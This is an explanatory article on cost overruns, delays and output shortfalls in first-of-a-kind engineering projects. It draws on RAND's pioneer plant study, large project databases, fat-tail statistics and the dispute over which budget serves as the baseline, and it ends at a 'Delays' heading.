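# Cost overruns and delays in first-of-a-kind engineering projects

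## What counts as a first-of-a-kind project and how an overrun is measured

A first-of-a-kind engineering project builds a design or process at full scale for the first time, such as a chemical plant that runs a new reaction or a power station with a new type of reactor. Such projects usually cost more and take longer than planned, and many produce less than intended. Some of these failures come from poor reasoning or bad incentives, while others come from facts that nobody could have learned without building the thing. The balance between the two matters for ordinary planning, and it limits what even a planner far more capable than any human could achieve.

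### Degrees of novelty

A first-of-a-kind (FOAK) project is the first full-scale example of a design or process, or one in which a large share of the technology is unproven at that scale. An Nth-of-a-kind (NOAK) project is a later copy, which benefits from experience with the first units. Most projects fall between the two. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) studied 44 plants for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, they measured novelty by counting new chemical steps, new equipment, new raw materials and large increases in size. A project that uses an old design can also have a new site or workforce.

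- New process: a plant turns oil shale into liquid fuel through chemical steps that no commercial plant has run.
- New equipment: early systems for removing sulphur from the exhaust of coal-fired power stations relied on absorber vessels with little operating history.
- New scale: some chemical companies go straight from the laboratory bench to commercial size and skip the pilot plant, a small version that shows whether the process works.
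- New site: several companies told Merrow and colleagues that they had overestimated how much they knew from an existing plant next door, and had badly underestimated the cost of the new one as a result.
- New workforce: at Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in the US state of Georgia, the industry had to develop supply chains and train skilled workers, according to *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (2025).

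A project can also be new only in how it combines familiar parts. In *Toward improved cost guidelines for advanced low-carbon technologies*, Rubin, Berghout and colleagues (2021) cover both kinds of novelty with contingency, which is money added to an estimate for items that designers cannot yet specify. Under the American guidelines they reproduce, estimators add 40% or more to the capital cost of a process that is only a concept with limited data, 20–35% once a small pilot plant has supplied data, and at most 10% once the process is in commercial use. For new combinations of parts, Rubin and colleagues propose a separate allowance of up to 20% of the cost of the newly joined components in the first commercial project. This allowance falls to at most 5% in the fourth and fifth projects and then to zero.

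There is no agreed value of N in "Nth-of-a-kind". Third Way's *Why FOAK Nuclear Reactors are So Expensive—and Worth the Cost* puts it at roughly the fifth reactor, while Rubin and colleagues give no number and call a technology mature when its cost levels off. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) uses a middle category, "between a first and Nth of a kind", for the next commercial plant after a first demonstration. In another study, the laboratory counts from the first plant in an order book. The same reactor could therefore be first by one count and third by another, so readers need to know what was new to interpret a claim about "first-of-a-kind costs".

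### From research to start-up

A process plant typically goes through five stages, and its owner makes several cost estimates along the way. Merrow and colleagues describe the sequence and give average durations for their sample.

Research and development took 25 months on average. Chemists and engineers establish that the process is feasible, sometimes with a small unit that tests one part of it. The industry calls the first estimates conceptual and uses them to screen out ideas that are too expensive. At this point the basic design can still change and there may be no site. Plant owners told the RAND team that they distrusted estimates from the developers of a process, who wanted to sell it and had seldom built a plant.

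Project definition, which averaged 14 months, fixes the plant's size, layout and main equipment, and the flows of material and energy through each unit. Engineers also begin to examine real sites. If technical doubts remain, the project may go back to research or the company may pay for a pilot plant. The first full review of the project's economics is based on the preliminary estimate at the end of this stage.

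Engineering design, at 20 months, turns sketches into drawings a contractor can build from. When the design is about 30% complete, estimators prepare the budget that managers will use to control spending. A final, "definitive" estimate may follow near the end of design, when suppliers have made firm bids.

Construction averaged 24 months. Late deliveries, labour shortages, bad weather and strikes cause most delays in this phase. Design errors rarely delay construction and usually stay hidden until start-up, which averaged seven months. During start-up, operators first run the equipment with air or water, then bring it to working temperature and pressure, and finally feed in the real materials. Design faults that appear at this stage are the most serious, because the plant is already built and the owner may have to rebuild part of it.

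The conventional accuracy range of an estimate narrows along this path, from about plus or minus 40% during research to plus or minus 5% for a definitive estimate. AACE International, the professional body for cost engineers, similarly sorts estimates into five classes. In its matrix for the process industries, which CanadaBuys (2021) reproduces, an estimate's class depends primarily on how completely the project is defined, and the estimating method is a secondary characteristic. Merrow and colleagues warn that a detailed, expensive estimate of a plant whose design is still uncertain is no more reliable than a quick one, and that managers may mistake it for a firm figure.

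Missing information mostly lowers an estimate, because estimators leave out items that the designers have not yet drawn. They also tend to assume an ideal site, which the RAND team called the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome", and they can be most optimistic where there are no specifications to contradict them. The problem extends well beyond chemicals. In *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979) had already found that incomplete definition, changes to the system and the level of innovation were common sources of error in weapons programmes, public works and energy plants.

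### Overruns, delays and shortfalls

Cost overrun is actual cost minus estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate. The dated estimate used in this comparison is called the baseline. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, add that the baseline must be consistent and that both figures must be in constant prices, so that general inflation does not count as overrun. Schedule overrun is the time taken beyond the planned duration, as a percentage of that duration.

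A plant can meet its budget and opening date and still have a performance shortfall, which means that it fails to make a product of acceptable quality in the quantity its designers assumed. Merrow and colleagues measured performance as average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a share of design capacity. They regarded 85% or more as good and 50% or less as poor, and they excluded losses caused by a lack of customers or raw materials. A plant that runs at half its capacity has nearly twice the capital cost per unit of product, even if its cost overrun is zero.

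Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in England, shows how much a measured overrun depends on the baseline. The French company EDF is building two European Pressurised Reactors (EPRs) there, a design it has also used elsewhere. When the project won approval in 2016, EDF put the cost at £18 billion in the prices of the time. It now expects £35 billion in 2015 prices, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about £48 billion in current prices, according to Renewable Energy Industry. EDF published several revisions in between. World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point C delayed until at least 2026* reported £22–23 billion after the first year of the pandemic, and its *EDF announces Hinkley Point C delay and rise in project cost* reported £31–34 billion, both in 2015 prices.

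| Baseline estimate | Latest estimate | Cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| £18bn (2016) | £48bn, current prices | 167% |
| £18bn (2016) | £35bn, 2015 prices | 94% |
| £22–23bn (early 2021) | £35bn, 2015 prices | 52–59% |
| £31–34bn (January 2024) | £35bn, 2015 prices | 3–13% |

The top row does not follow the constant-price rule, so its overrun includes years of general inflation. The second row is close to the proper measure for the 2016 decision, with a small mismatch between 2015 and 2016 prices. All four rows are provisional because the plant is unfinished. BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026) dates the first reactor to 2030, and EDF has warned that a slip to 2031 would add another £1 billion.

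The percentage overrun in the schedule also depends on the starting date. Construction of the first reactor began in December 2018, and EDF originally planned to start it up by the end of 2025, seven years later. Start-up at the end of 2030 would make it twelve years, an overrun of 71%. Measured from the approval in 2016, the same five-year delay would turn about nine years into fourteen, an overrun of 56%.

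The right baseline depends on the purpose. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the formal decision to build, because they want to know whether the decision-makers had good information. Their critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at the signing of contracts, which comes later and on average gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that this later baseline is suitable for judging contractors. They also point out that the real commitment often comes long before the formal decision, so their own figures understate the overrun. For example, full engineering design can account for 10% or more of a process plant's total cost, and Merrow and colleagues remark that a company that pays for it has normally, in effect, decided to build. The company has then committed itself on the basis of a preliminary estimate.

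The RAND team chose to exclude the effects of unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes of scope, which it defined as an owner's voluntary decision to alter the plant's capacity or products. In the team's example, an estimator allows for 10% inflation on a $5 million piece of equipment and budgets $5.5 million, but the market price rises to $7 million. The measure excludes the extra $1.5 million because its cause is external to the project. If engineers instead found that the equipment could not do its job and bought a more expensive model, the extra cost would count. When a plant's capacity changed, the team adjusted the estimate before comparing it with the final cost, usually multiplying it by the ratio of new to old capacity raised to the power 0.6. A $100 million estimate for a plant whose capacity later grew by half would become 100 × 1.5^0.6, or about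 $128 million.

These adjustments are useful for judging what estimators could have known, but less useful to an investor who has to pay the full cost. They also make overruns from the RAND study not directly comparable with those from databases that leave such effects in.

RAND also reported its results as an estimate ratio, which is estimated cost divided by actual cost. A plant with a ratio of 0.5 cost twice its estimate, an overrun of 100%. For a single plant, the overrun equals one divided by the ratio, minus one, but applying this formula to an average ratio does not give the average overrun. If one plant meets its estimate and another costs three times its estimate, their ratios are 1 and 0.33. The mean ratio is 0.67, which converts to an overrun of 50%, while the mean of their actual overruns, 0% and 200%, is 100%. The RAND team chose the ratio partly because a few extreme cases distort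 it less.

### A wrong forecast and an expensive plant

All these measures compare a plant's actual results with predictions. A large overrun means that the prediction was too low, but it doesn't show whether the plant was badly designed or whether anyone could have built it for less.

Suppose that plants of a new type cost $800 million each, and that one in four has a fault that costs another $400 million to correct. A forecaster who knows these odds but cannot tell which plants have the fault predicts the average, $900 million, for every plant. Three out of four plants then come in 11% under the forecast and the fourth comes in 33% over, so the average overrun is zero. A quarter of the plants still need a redesign, and the owners still pay for it. The better forecast does not reduce construction costs, although it may lead some owners not to build. To save the $400 million, someone who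 understands the process itself would have to find the fault in the drawings.

Real projects also show that higher costs need not mean large overruns. New environmental and safety rules made process plants more expensive in the 1970s, and Merrow and colleagues expected to find that the rules had caused many low estimates. They reported that they had been "almost completely wrong", because estimators had anticipated most of the changes and the forecast error was small. First plants also have expenses that a good estimator can foresee, many of which a mature plant can avoid. Rubin and colleagues mention oversized vessels, longer construction and more expensive financing, and note that early sulphur-removal systems often had a complete spare line of absorbers in case one failed.

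Conversely, an innovative plant may overrun its estimate badly and still cost less than the older technology it replaces. An overrun is therefore evidence about the forecast. Judging whether someone could have avoided the expense, delay or redesign requires separate evidence.

### Three kinds of cause

A plant might shut down in its second year because acid has eaten through a pipe. The hole could have come about in any of three ways.

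In one case, the company had a test report showing that the alloy fails above a certain temperature and a flow sheet showing that the pipe would run hotter than that, but nobody compared the two. This is a cognitive cause, meaning that people failed to draw a conclusion that the information available at the time supported.

In another, an engineer did put them together and asked for a better alloy, but a manager refused, to keep the estimate below the board's limit. This cause is institutional, meaning that incentives, contracts, regulation, politics or the loss of skills produced the failure even though someone knew or could have known better.

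In the third case, the acid came from a trace impurity that built up over 14 months as the plant recycled its liquids. No laboratory had run the loop for that long, and existing chemistry gave no reason to expect the reaction. This is a physical cause, meaning a fact that people could discover only by testing, building, operating or waiting. Physical causes also include processes that more knowledge cannot speed up, such as the setting of concrete.

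Real cases are harder to classify, partly because of hindsight. Merrow and colleagues observe that after a failure the problem often looks obvious, and people say things like "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." Sometimes the warning had been documented. But a large project generates thousands of possible warnings, and one that stands out afterward may have looked like all the others at the time. The RAND team thought that the ability to foresee problems in complex new systems is always limited. They were describing human engineers, and how much more a better reasoner could foresee is a separate question.

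The reasoner here is a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including designing engineering projects, reading technical records and forecasting costs. This definition covers only thinking ability, so a superintelligence that joined the acid plant's design team would begin with the measurements people had already taken, and its power to overrule the manager would depend on the authority the owners gave it.

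## What large project databases show

The largest databases on overruns compare budgets with final costs for thousands of projects, from roads to software. Most of these projects build something familiar, but their overruns are still a useful baseline for judging first-of-a-kind projects and give an idea of how bad the worst cases can be.

### Overruns by type of project

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has assembled the biggest of these databases with his colleagues. It holds more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. Of these, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. Fewer than 1% met both targets and delivered the promised benefits.

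*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) breaks down cost overruns by project type, using the group's data as of 2023. The overruns are in constant prices, and the group normally measures them against the budget at the decision to build. The table shows about half of the types.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
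| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 51% | 16% |
| Thermal power | 189 | 18% | 44% | 13% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% |
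| Electricity transmission | 54 | 5% | 63% | 4% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

The full breakdown covers 11,735 projects of 25 types. IT projects make up 46% of them and nuclear power stations less than 2%, so an average for the whole database mostly reflects IT and road projects. The mean overrun is about 50% overall and about 30% without IT.

The 91.5% figure also includes late projects that stayed within budget, so it is higher than the rate of cost overrun. About 48% of the projects in the breakdown met their budget. If the same share holds for the full database, around 40% of all projects met their budget but finished late.

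### Energy projects and very large projects

Benjamin Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent assembled a separate database of power plants and transmission lines. *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* describes 401 projects in 57 countries, built between 1936 and 2014. *Construction cost overruns and electricity infrastructure* reports that planners underestimated the cost of three in four projects, and that only 39 cost exactly what planners had estimated. A further article by the three researchers puts the combined overrun at $388 billion and the average overrun per project at 66.3%.

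Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* summarises the team's tests of several explanations for overruns. Larger dams had bigger and more frequent overruns, while nuclear plants overran at every size. Larger thermal, wind, solar and transmission projects overran less than smaller ones. Transmission builders improved with experience, and wind and solar builders improved slightly, but nuclear overruns became somewhat more common over time. The quality of a country's institutions made little difference.

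Sovacool later led a larger Boston University study, published in 2025. According to Laura Hurley, writing for the university, it covered 662 energy projects in 83 countries, built between 1936 and 2024 for a total of $1.358 trillion. More than 60% exceeded their planned construction cost. The average project cost 40% more and took almost two years longer than planned.

pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) gives the results by technology. Nuclear plants cost 102.5% more than planned on average, hydroelectric projects 36.7% and geothermal plants 20.7%, with average delays of 35, 27 and 11 months. Cost overruns were 14.9% for carbon capture, 10.7% for bioenergy, 6.4% for hydrogen and 5.2% for wind. Solar photovoltaic plants and transmission lines came in slightly under budget. Of these nine technologies, only nuclear is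 above the overall average of 40%, so that average depends heavily on how many nuclear plants the sample contains.

The Oxford and Boston groups rank technologies by cost overrun in much the same order, with nuclear power at the top, dams next, and solar and transmission at the bottom. They disagree more about the amounts. Dams average 71% in the Oxford breakdown, nearly twice the Boston figure for hydroelectric projects. The choice of countries may explain some of this difference. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), a study of 245 dams, found a mean cost overrun of 11% in North America and 104% elsewhere. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives an average schedule overrun for dams of 42% and a median of 27%, and only nuclear plants did worse.

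In RAND's *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (1988), Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden examined 52 civilian projects that cost from $500 million to more than $10 billion in 1984 dollars. They advised sponsors to question whether new technology, construction techniques or design approaches were essential to the project. They also urged sponsors to study political, legal and cultural conditions while defining the project.

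### Fat tails

The average cost overrun can be very different from the typical one. For large dams, *Big is Fragile* (2016) gives a mean of 96% but a median of 27%. Two in ten dams cost more than double their estimate, and one in ten cost more than triple. This distribution has a fat tail, meaning extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average.

Statisticians often describe such a tail with a Pareto distribution. A project's cost ratio is its actual cost divided by its estimated cost. If the tail begins at a ratio of u, the share of projects in the tail with a ratio above some higher value x is (u/x)^a. The smaller the tail parameter a, the fatter the tail and the more slowly extreme cases become rare. Half of the dams that cost at least twice their estimate cost at least three times their estimate, so (2/3)^a = 0.5 and a is about 1.7. This is a rough estimate because the dam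 figures are rounded.

When a is greater than 1, the average cost ratio in the tail is a × u / (a − 1). If the tail begins at u = 1.5, an overrun of 50%, and a = 4, the average is 4 × 1.5 / 3 = 2.0, so the projects that pass 50% finish 100% over budget on average. If a = 2 instead, the average is 2 × 1.5 / 1 = 3.0, an overrun of 200%.

If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The tail can be divided into bands that each end at twice the cost ratio where they begin: 1.5 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 12 and so on. When a = 2, each band has a quarter as many projects as the band before it, at twice the ratio, so it adds half as much to the average. The bands add 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on, which total 3.0. When a = 1, each band has half as many projects as the one before it, at twice the ratio, so every band adds the same amount, about 1.04, and the total grows without limit.

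*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 project types and found that only IT had a tail exponent (alpha) at or below 1, which means its theoretical average is infinite. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* gives the value as 0.92. Any actual sample has a finite average, but that average never stabilizes as the sample grows, because a few new extreme cases can still move it a long way.

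The published average cost overrun for IT projects has changed a lot. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported a mean overrun of 27% in 1,471 projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found a mean of 80% in 4,677 projects, although the median project met its budget. One small software job in the later sample had a budget of $1,500 but cost $425,000, which alone adds about six percentage points to the mean.

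In the 2023 breakdown, the IT projects with the largest overruns account for the entire mean IT overrun. According to strategy+business, 18% of IT projects ran more than 50% over budget, and their average overrun was 447%. If all the others had exactly met their budgets, the mean would have been about 80%. The actual mean was 73%, so the others must have come in slightly under budget on average.

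Whether IT has an infinite mean depends on where the tail begins. In their 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues started it at a cost ratio of 2 and obtained a value equivalent to a = 1.3, which gives a finite mean. (They report 2.3, the exponent of the density function, which is larger by one.) The value fell below 1 only when they started the tail at ratios between about 7 and 19. IT may also not be unique. Budzier and Flyvbjerg mention that their group had earlier found an infinite mean for the Olympic Games, but that estimate is uncertain because there were so few Games to analyse.

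The 2022 study also suggests that overruns may come from chain reactions, in which a fault in one part of a system forces changes in many others that depend on it. A computer simulation of this process produced a power-law tail, which makes the explanation plausible but is not evidence that chain reactions caused the overruns in the sample.

### How projects enter the samples

None of these databases is a random sample. For the 2022 IT study, the researchers contacted 367 firms, and 29 agreed to supply data. Nearly half the projects came from American government agencies, through freedom of information requests. The researchers left out terminated projects because organisations seldom record a final cost for them.

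They argue that these gaps make the results look better than they should. Firms that keep good records and share them probably manage projects better than firms that refuse, and owners tend to cancel projects that are in serious trouble. Flyvbjerg and colleagues make a similar argument about their transport data, adding that managers with several cost figures to choose from may provide the most flattering ones.

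These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured the overall bias. Some of it could be in the opposite direction, because famous failures attract auditors and journalists and so leave more public records. Outsiders cannot easily check, since many owners supply data only under non-disclosure agreements. CleanTechnica's *Adventures In Missing The Point* (2023) notes that data on individual Chinese projects remain difficult to get, which matters particularly for dams, railways and reactors.

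The absence of cancelled projects from these databases is a bigger problem for new technology. If a company abandons a half-built plant because the process doesn't work, it loses the money it spent. But the project has no final cost to compare with the estimate, so the average overrun excludes it.

Some of the most striking averages also come from few projects, such as the 238% average overrun for nuclear waste storage, which is based on 23. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that about a fifth of nuclear projects had overruns above 200–300%, and that storage projects followed a similar pattern up to 300%. A fifth of 23 is four or five projects, so one more or one fewer overrun of that size could change the mean substantially.

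### The dispute over baselines

In an early sample of 258 transport projects, 86% exceeded the budget set at the decision to build, and the average overrun was 28%. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who prefer to measure overruns from the signing of contracts, directed their main criticism at this sample.

The critics argue that using this early budget inflates the results. No international standard sets how detailed an estimate must be when a government decides to build, and countries differ in their laws, funding and approval procedures. One government might approve a project from a sketch while another waits for a nearly complete design. The critics therefore consider it nonsensical to compare the accuracy of estimates across the sample.

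In reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that there is no standard for how detailed a budget must be, but they still measure overruns from the budget decision-makers relied on, however rough. They add that percentage overruns can be compared even where absolute costs cannot, and that researchers can study national differences as possible causes of overrun. Their best evidence that overruns are common even from the critics' baseline is one of Love's own studies, in which 95% of 58 Australian transport projects exceeded the budget set at contract signing.

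Another objection is that the sample was too small. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui calculated that a representative sample needed 383 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the size of the population hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample, and that their results are statistically significant. This answers the objection about random error, but a significance test cannot detect bias in how projects entered the sample, and adding more projects in the same way would not remove it.

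The two sides also interpret the same Australian evidence differently. The critics cite the Grattan Institute, a think tank, which concluded that most Australian transport projects finish close to their announced cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the institute lacked early cost data for 68% of its projects and assumed that none of these projects had overrun early on. Among 51 projects for which the institute collected its own data, 65% overran, and the average overrun was 52%.

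On this evidence, the choice of baseline does not fully account for overruns, though it matters most for novel projects, whose early estimates are the least complete. The dispute over whether bias is the root cause of overruns does not depend on this choice.

### Novelty, size and custom design

Most projects in these databases are not first-of-a-kind, and the averages for each project type combine those that are with the rest. The nuclear power category, for instance, includes both new reactor designs and later copies.

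Project type is a poor proxy for novelty. In the Boston data, hydroelectric projects, which use mature technology, overran by more than carbon capture or hydrogen projects, which use newer technology. The Olympic Games overran every time, although they didn't depend on unproven engineering. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, which was highly novel, went 450% over budget, according to strategy+business.

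Project types also differ in size, regulation and construction method, so comparing their average overruns cannot isolate the effect of new technology. In Sovacool's 401 projects, the average nuclear project had a capacity of 987 megawatts and the average solar project 39, according to Grist. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) counts nuclear plants among the largest infrastructure ever built. Nuclear plants also face strict safety regulation and need years of custom work on site, while a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels.

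Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to modularity, the use of standard parts that builders can repeat many times. He told Inside Climate News in *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* that people are "very bad at getting things right the first time" and learn by trial and error. In the comparison of 23 types, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest custom design and hasty decisions as further, untested reasons for IT's extreme overruns.

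*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) examines the tendency of planners and managers to see their decisions as singular, and relates it to project performance. Perceived uniqueness can differ from technical novelty, since a manager can see an ordinary office building as unique and an engineer can wrongly see a new chemical process as routine. To isolate the effect of new technology, researchers need projects of similar type and size, with a record of how much of each design was unproven when its owner made the estimate.

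## RAND's statistical study of pioneer process plants

Merrow and colleagues collected data on 44 process plants in the United States and Canada. The US Department of Energy paid for the work to find out what plants that make liquid fuel from coal or oil shale would actually cost. Too few of those plants existed to study, so the RAND team chose chemical, oil and minerals plants that resembled them. The team then looked for facts that an owner could learn early in a project and use to predict the error in the cost estimate.

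### The plants and their estimates

Thirty-four companies supplied data, and together they made well over half of American chemical sales in 1978. Most of the plants used some unproven technology, but the team kept a few standard ones as a baseline. The cost analysis covers 106 estimates for 40 plants, and the output analysis covers 43.

Planners at the time expected estimates to be sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. The table compares the accuracy they assumed with the estimate ratios the RAND team found after removing the effects of inflation and other outside events.

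| Estimate | Range planners assumed | Mean ratio found | Range within one standard deviation | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 0.60–1.40 | 0.49 | 0.27–0.72 | 7 |
| Between research and preliminary | 0.70–1.30 | 0.62 | 0.40–0.85 | 18 |
| Preliminary | 0.80–1.20 | 0.78 | 0.63–0.92 | 30 |
| Budget | 0.90–1.10 | 0.83 | 0.71–0.95 | 27 |
| Definitive | 0.95–1.05 | 0.93 | 0.85–1.01 | 24 |

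The average estimate was too low at every stage, and the early estimates varied a great deal. Doubling every research estimate would roughly correct the average, but many of the doubled estimates would still range from about half to nearly one and a half times the final cost. The rows also cover different sets of plants, and the top row has only seven estimates, so the steady improvement down the table may partly reflect differences between the plants.

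Before any adjustment, the average estimate was about 27% below the final cost. Many people in the industry blamed outside events for low estimates, but Merrow and colleagues attributed only about a quarter of the shortfall to inflation, regulation, changes of scope and bad luck combined. Inflation forecasts were wrong for 36 of the 40 plants, and ten faced unexpected new regulations. Strikes, bad weather, shortages and similar trouble affected 11 plants and accounted for 3.4% of the shortfall.

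The companies themselves reported the cost of most of these events. If they attributed too much of the cost to outside causes, the true external share is even smaller.

### The cost equation

To explain the remaining error, the team used multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors adds to or subtracts from a result when the others stay the same. The best equation was:

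Estimate ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297 × PCTNEW − 0.02125 × IMPURITIES − 0.01137 × COMPLEXITY + 0.00111 × INCLUSIVENESS − d × PROJECT DEFINITION

The value of d is 0.0636 while the process is still in research and 0.0401 once pilot work has supplied enough data to start designing a commercial plant.

| Variable | Meaning | Scale | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCTNEW | Share of the estimated cost in technology with no previous commercial use | 0–100% | 28.7 |
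| IMPURITIES | Engineers' rating of the trouble that impurities caused during development | 0–5 | 2.3 |
| COMPLEXITY | Number of linked process steps | 1 or more | 5.7 |
| INCLUSIVENESS | Share of three checklist items that the estimate covers | 0–100% | 35.8 |
| PROJECT DEFINITION | How much engineering and site work is still missing | 2 (complete) to 8 (none) | 3.8 |

PCTNEW correlated more strongly with cost error than any of the team's other measures of novelty, including the number of new steps and whether the company was using the technology for the first time. Each increase of 10 percentage points in PCTNEW lowers the expected ratio by about 0.03.

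Impurities are a particular problem in plants that recycle their materials, because traces build up and can corrode equipment or spoil the catalyst that speeds up the main reaction. Engineers then have to add a unit to clean the stream or pay for a more resistant alloy. A rating of corrosion trouble predicted errors almost as well as the impurity rating.

The checklist items in INCLUSIVENESS are land, initial stocks and spare parts, and staff costs before the plant opens. The RAND team doubted that these items mattered much in themselves. Including them probably indicated that an estimator had been thorough, although some companies may have kept their accounts differently.

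PROJECT DEFINITION is the sum of two scores, each ranging from 1 (complete work) to 4 (little or no work). One measures how far the engineering has progressed. The other averages the quality of information on the plant's layout, soil and groundwater, environmental requirements, and health and safety requirements. Poor definition does more harm while a process is still in research, so d is larger at that stage.

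The equation accounted for 83% of the variation in the estimate ratio. Its prediction was within 0.05 of the true ratio for 50 of the 106 estimates and within 0.15 for 100 of them. A simpler version with only new technology, impurities and project definition accounted for 73%.

### A worked example

A plant might have 60% of its estimated cost in new technology, an impurity rating of 4, eight process steps and one of the three checklist items in its estimate. The new technology then subtracts 0.178 from the starting value of 1.122, the impurities subtract 0.085 and the eight steps subtract 0.091. The checklist item adds 0.037, bringing the total to 0.805 before the adjustment for project definition.

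If the process is still in research and the definition score is 7, the adjustment is 7 × 0.0636, or 0.445. The expected ratio is 0.36, so the plant will cost about 2.8 times its estimate. The next table follows the same plant as its owner learns more, assuming the other variables do not change and the final cost is $278 million.

| State of the project | Definition score | Expected ratio | Estimate | Final cost ÷ estimate |
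|---|---|---|---|---|
| In research, barely defined | 7 | 0.36 | $100m | 2.8 |
| In research, partly defined | 4 | 0.55 | $153m | 1.8 |
| Process demonstrated, partly defined | 4 | 0.64 | $179m | 1.6 |
| Process demonstrated, fully defined | 2 | 0.72 | $202m | 1.4 |

The plant doesn't become cheaper as the ratio improves. The estimate rises because engineers discover costs that were there all along.

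The initial estimate leaves out $178 million in costs. Engineering and site studies reveal about $75 million of this, $53 million before the process is demonstrated and $22 million afterward. Physical trials of the process reveal another $26 million.

This split depends on whether trials or engineering comes first. Trials would uncover $46 million in costs if they came before any further engineering, but only $13 million if they came after all of it. The second order may not be realistic, because no project in the sample reached full definition while its process was still in research. Designers need data from trials to finish their drawings, and even the engineering share includes some physical work, such as soil surveys. Engineering done only on paper therefore probably uncovers less than $75 million.

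The estimate is still about $77 million too low when the design is complete and the process has worked at a smaller scale. Almost all of this shortfall is associated with new technology and impurities. The same plant without new technology or impurity problems would have an expected ratio of estimated to actual cost of 0.99.

A pilot plant does not reduce PCTNEW, because Merrow and colleagues counted technology as new until someone had used it commercially. They advised that a demonstration plant should at least use equipment the same size as the commercial plant's to reduce the risk much. They found no relationship between the type or size of a project's pilot facilities and the project's results, although gaps in the data weakened that test.

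### Output after start-up

The plants produced about 40% of their design capacity in their first three months and 72% in months 7 to 12. Twenty-two of the 43 missed the usual minimum target of 85% in the later period, and almost a quarter produced 50% or less. The owners of many of these worst plants later permanently lowered the official capacity, and most reported losing money.

In the team's example, the owner of a $1.6 billion oil shale plant could earn a 15% return by selling oil at less than $40 a barrel if output averaged 85% of capacity. At an average of 50%, the price would have to exceed $60. Even a plant that ran at 90% for most of its life would need a price above $50 if output in its first three years was only 30%.

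Four variables predicted output in months 7 to 12:

Output (% of capacity) = 85.77 − 9.69 × NEWSTEPS + 0.33 × BALANCE EQUATIONS − 4.12 × WASTE − 17.91 × SOLIDS

NEWSTEPS is the number of process steps that use technology new to commercial use. BALANCE EQUATIONS is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balances that engineers took from earlier plants. WASTE is a 0-to-5 rating of trouble with waste handling during development. SOLIDS is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise.

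A liquids plant with one new step, 80% of its balances from earlier plants and a waste rating of 2 would produce about 94% of capacity. A solids plant with four new steps, 20% of its balances from earlier plants and a waste rating of 3 would produce about 23%. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in output, with a standard error of 9.3 percentage points. It is less reliable at the extremes, where a plant with the best possible score on every variable would produce an implausible 119% of capacity.

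The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of capacity, against 66% for the rest. The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of plant cost they accounted for, because process steps run in sequence and the failure of an inexpensive one can stop the whole plant. If each of four new steps worked 90% of the time, and they failed independently, all four would work at once only 66% of the time. Neither the total number of steps nor new combinations of proven steps improved the prediction, and plant size had no detectable effect.

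Heat and mass balances are the equations for the energy and materials that enter and leave each step. Engineers use them to size every pump, vessel and heat exchanger, so a wrong balance can leave a plant with equipment too small for the real flow. If engineers have no measurements from an earlier plant, they can calculate the balances from chemical theory, but if the theory is incomplete, the real flows will differ from the calculated ones.

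An error also spreads downstream. Engineers can take nearly all the balances from existing plants if only the last of ten steps is new, but if the first step is new, they have to guess what it will feed to the other nine. Merrow and colleagues suspected this was why the balances were such a strong predictor. The number of new steps alone explained about 45% of the variation in output, and adding the balances raised this to 80%.

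Plants that processed solids averaged 49% of capacity, while liquid and gas plants averaged 84%. Engineers had taken 26% of the solids plants' balances from earlier plants, compared with 69% for the others. With the coefficient of 0.33, this difference accounts for about 14 of the 35 percentage points between the two groups. Processing solids lowers performance by another 18 points even when the other three variables are equal. The RAND team strongly suspected that this was because theory and instruments for solids were much more primitive than those for liquids and gases, but its data could not establish the reason.

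### Delays

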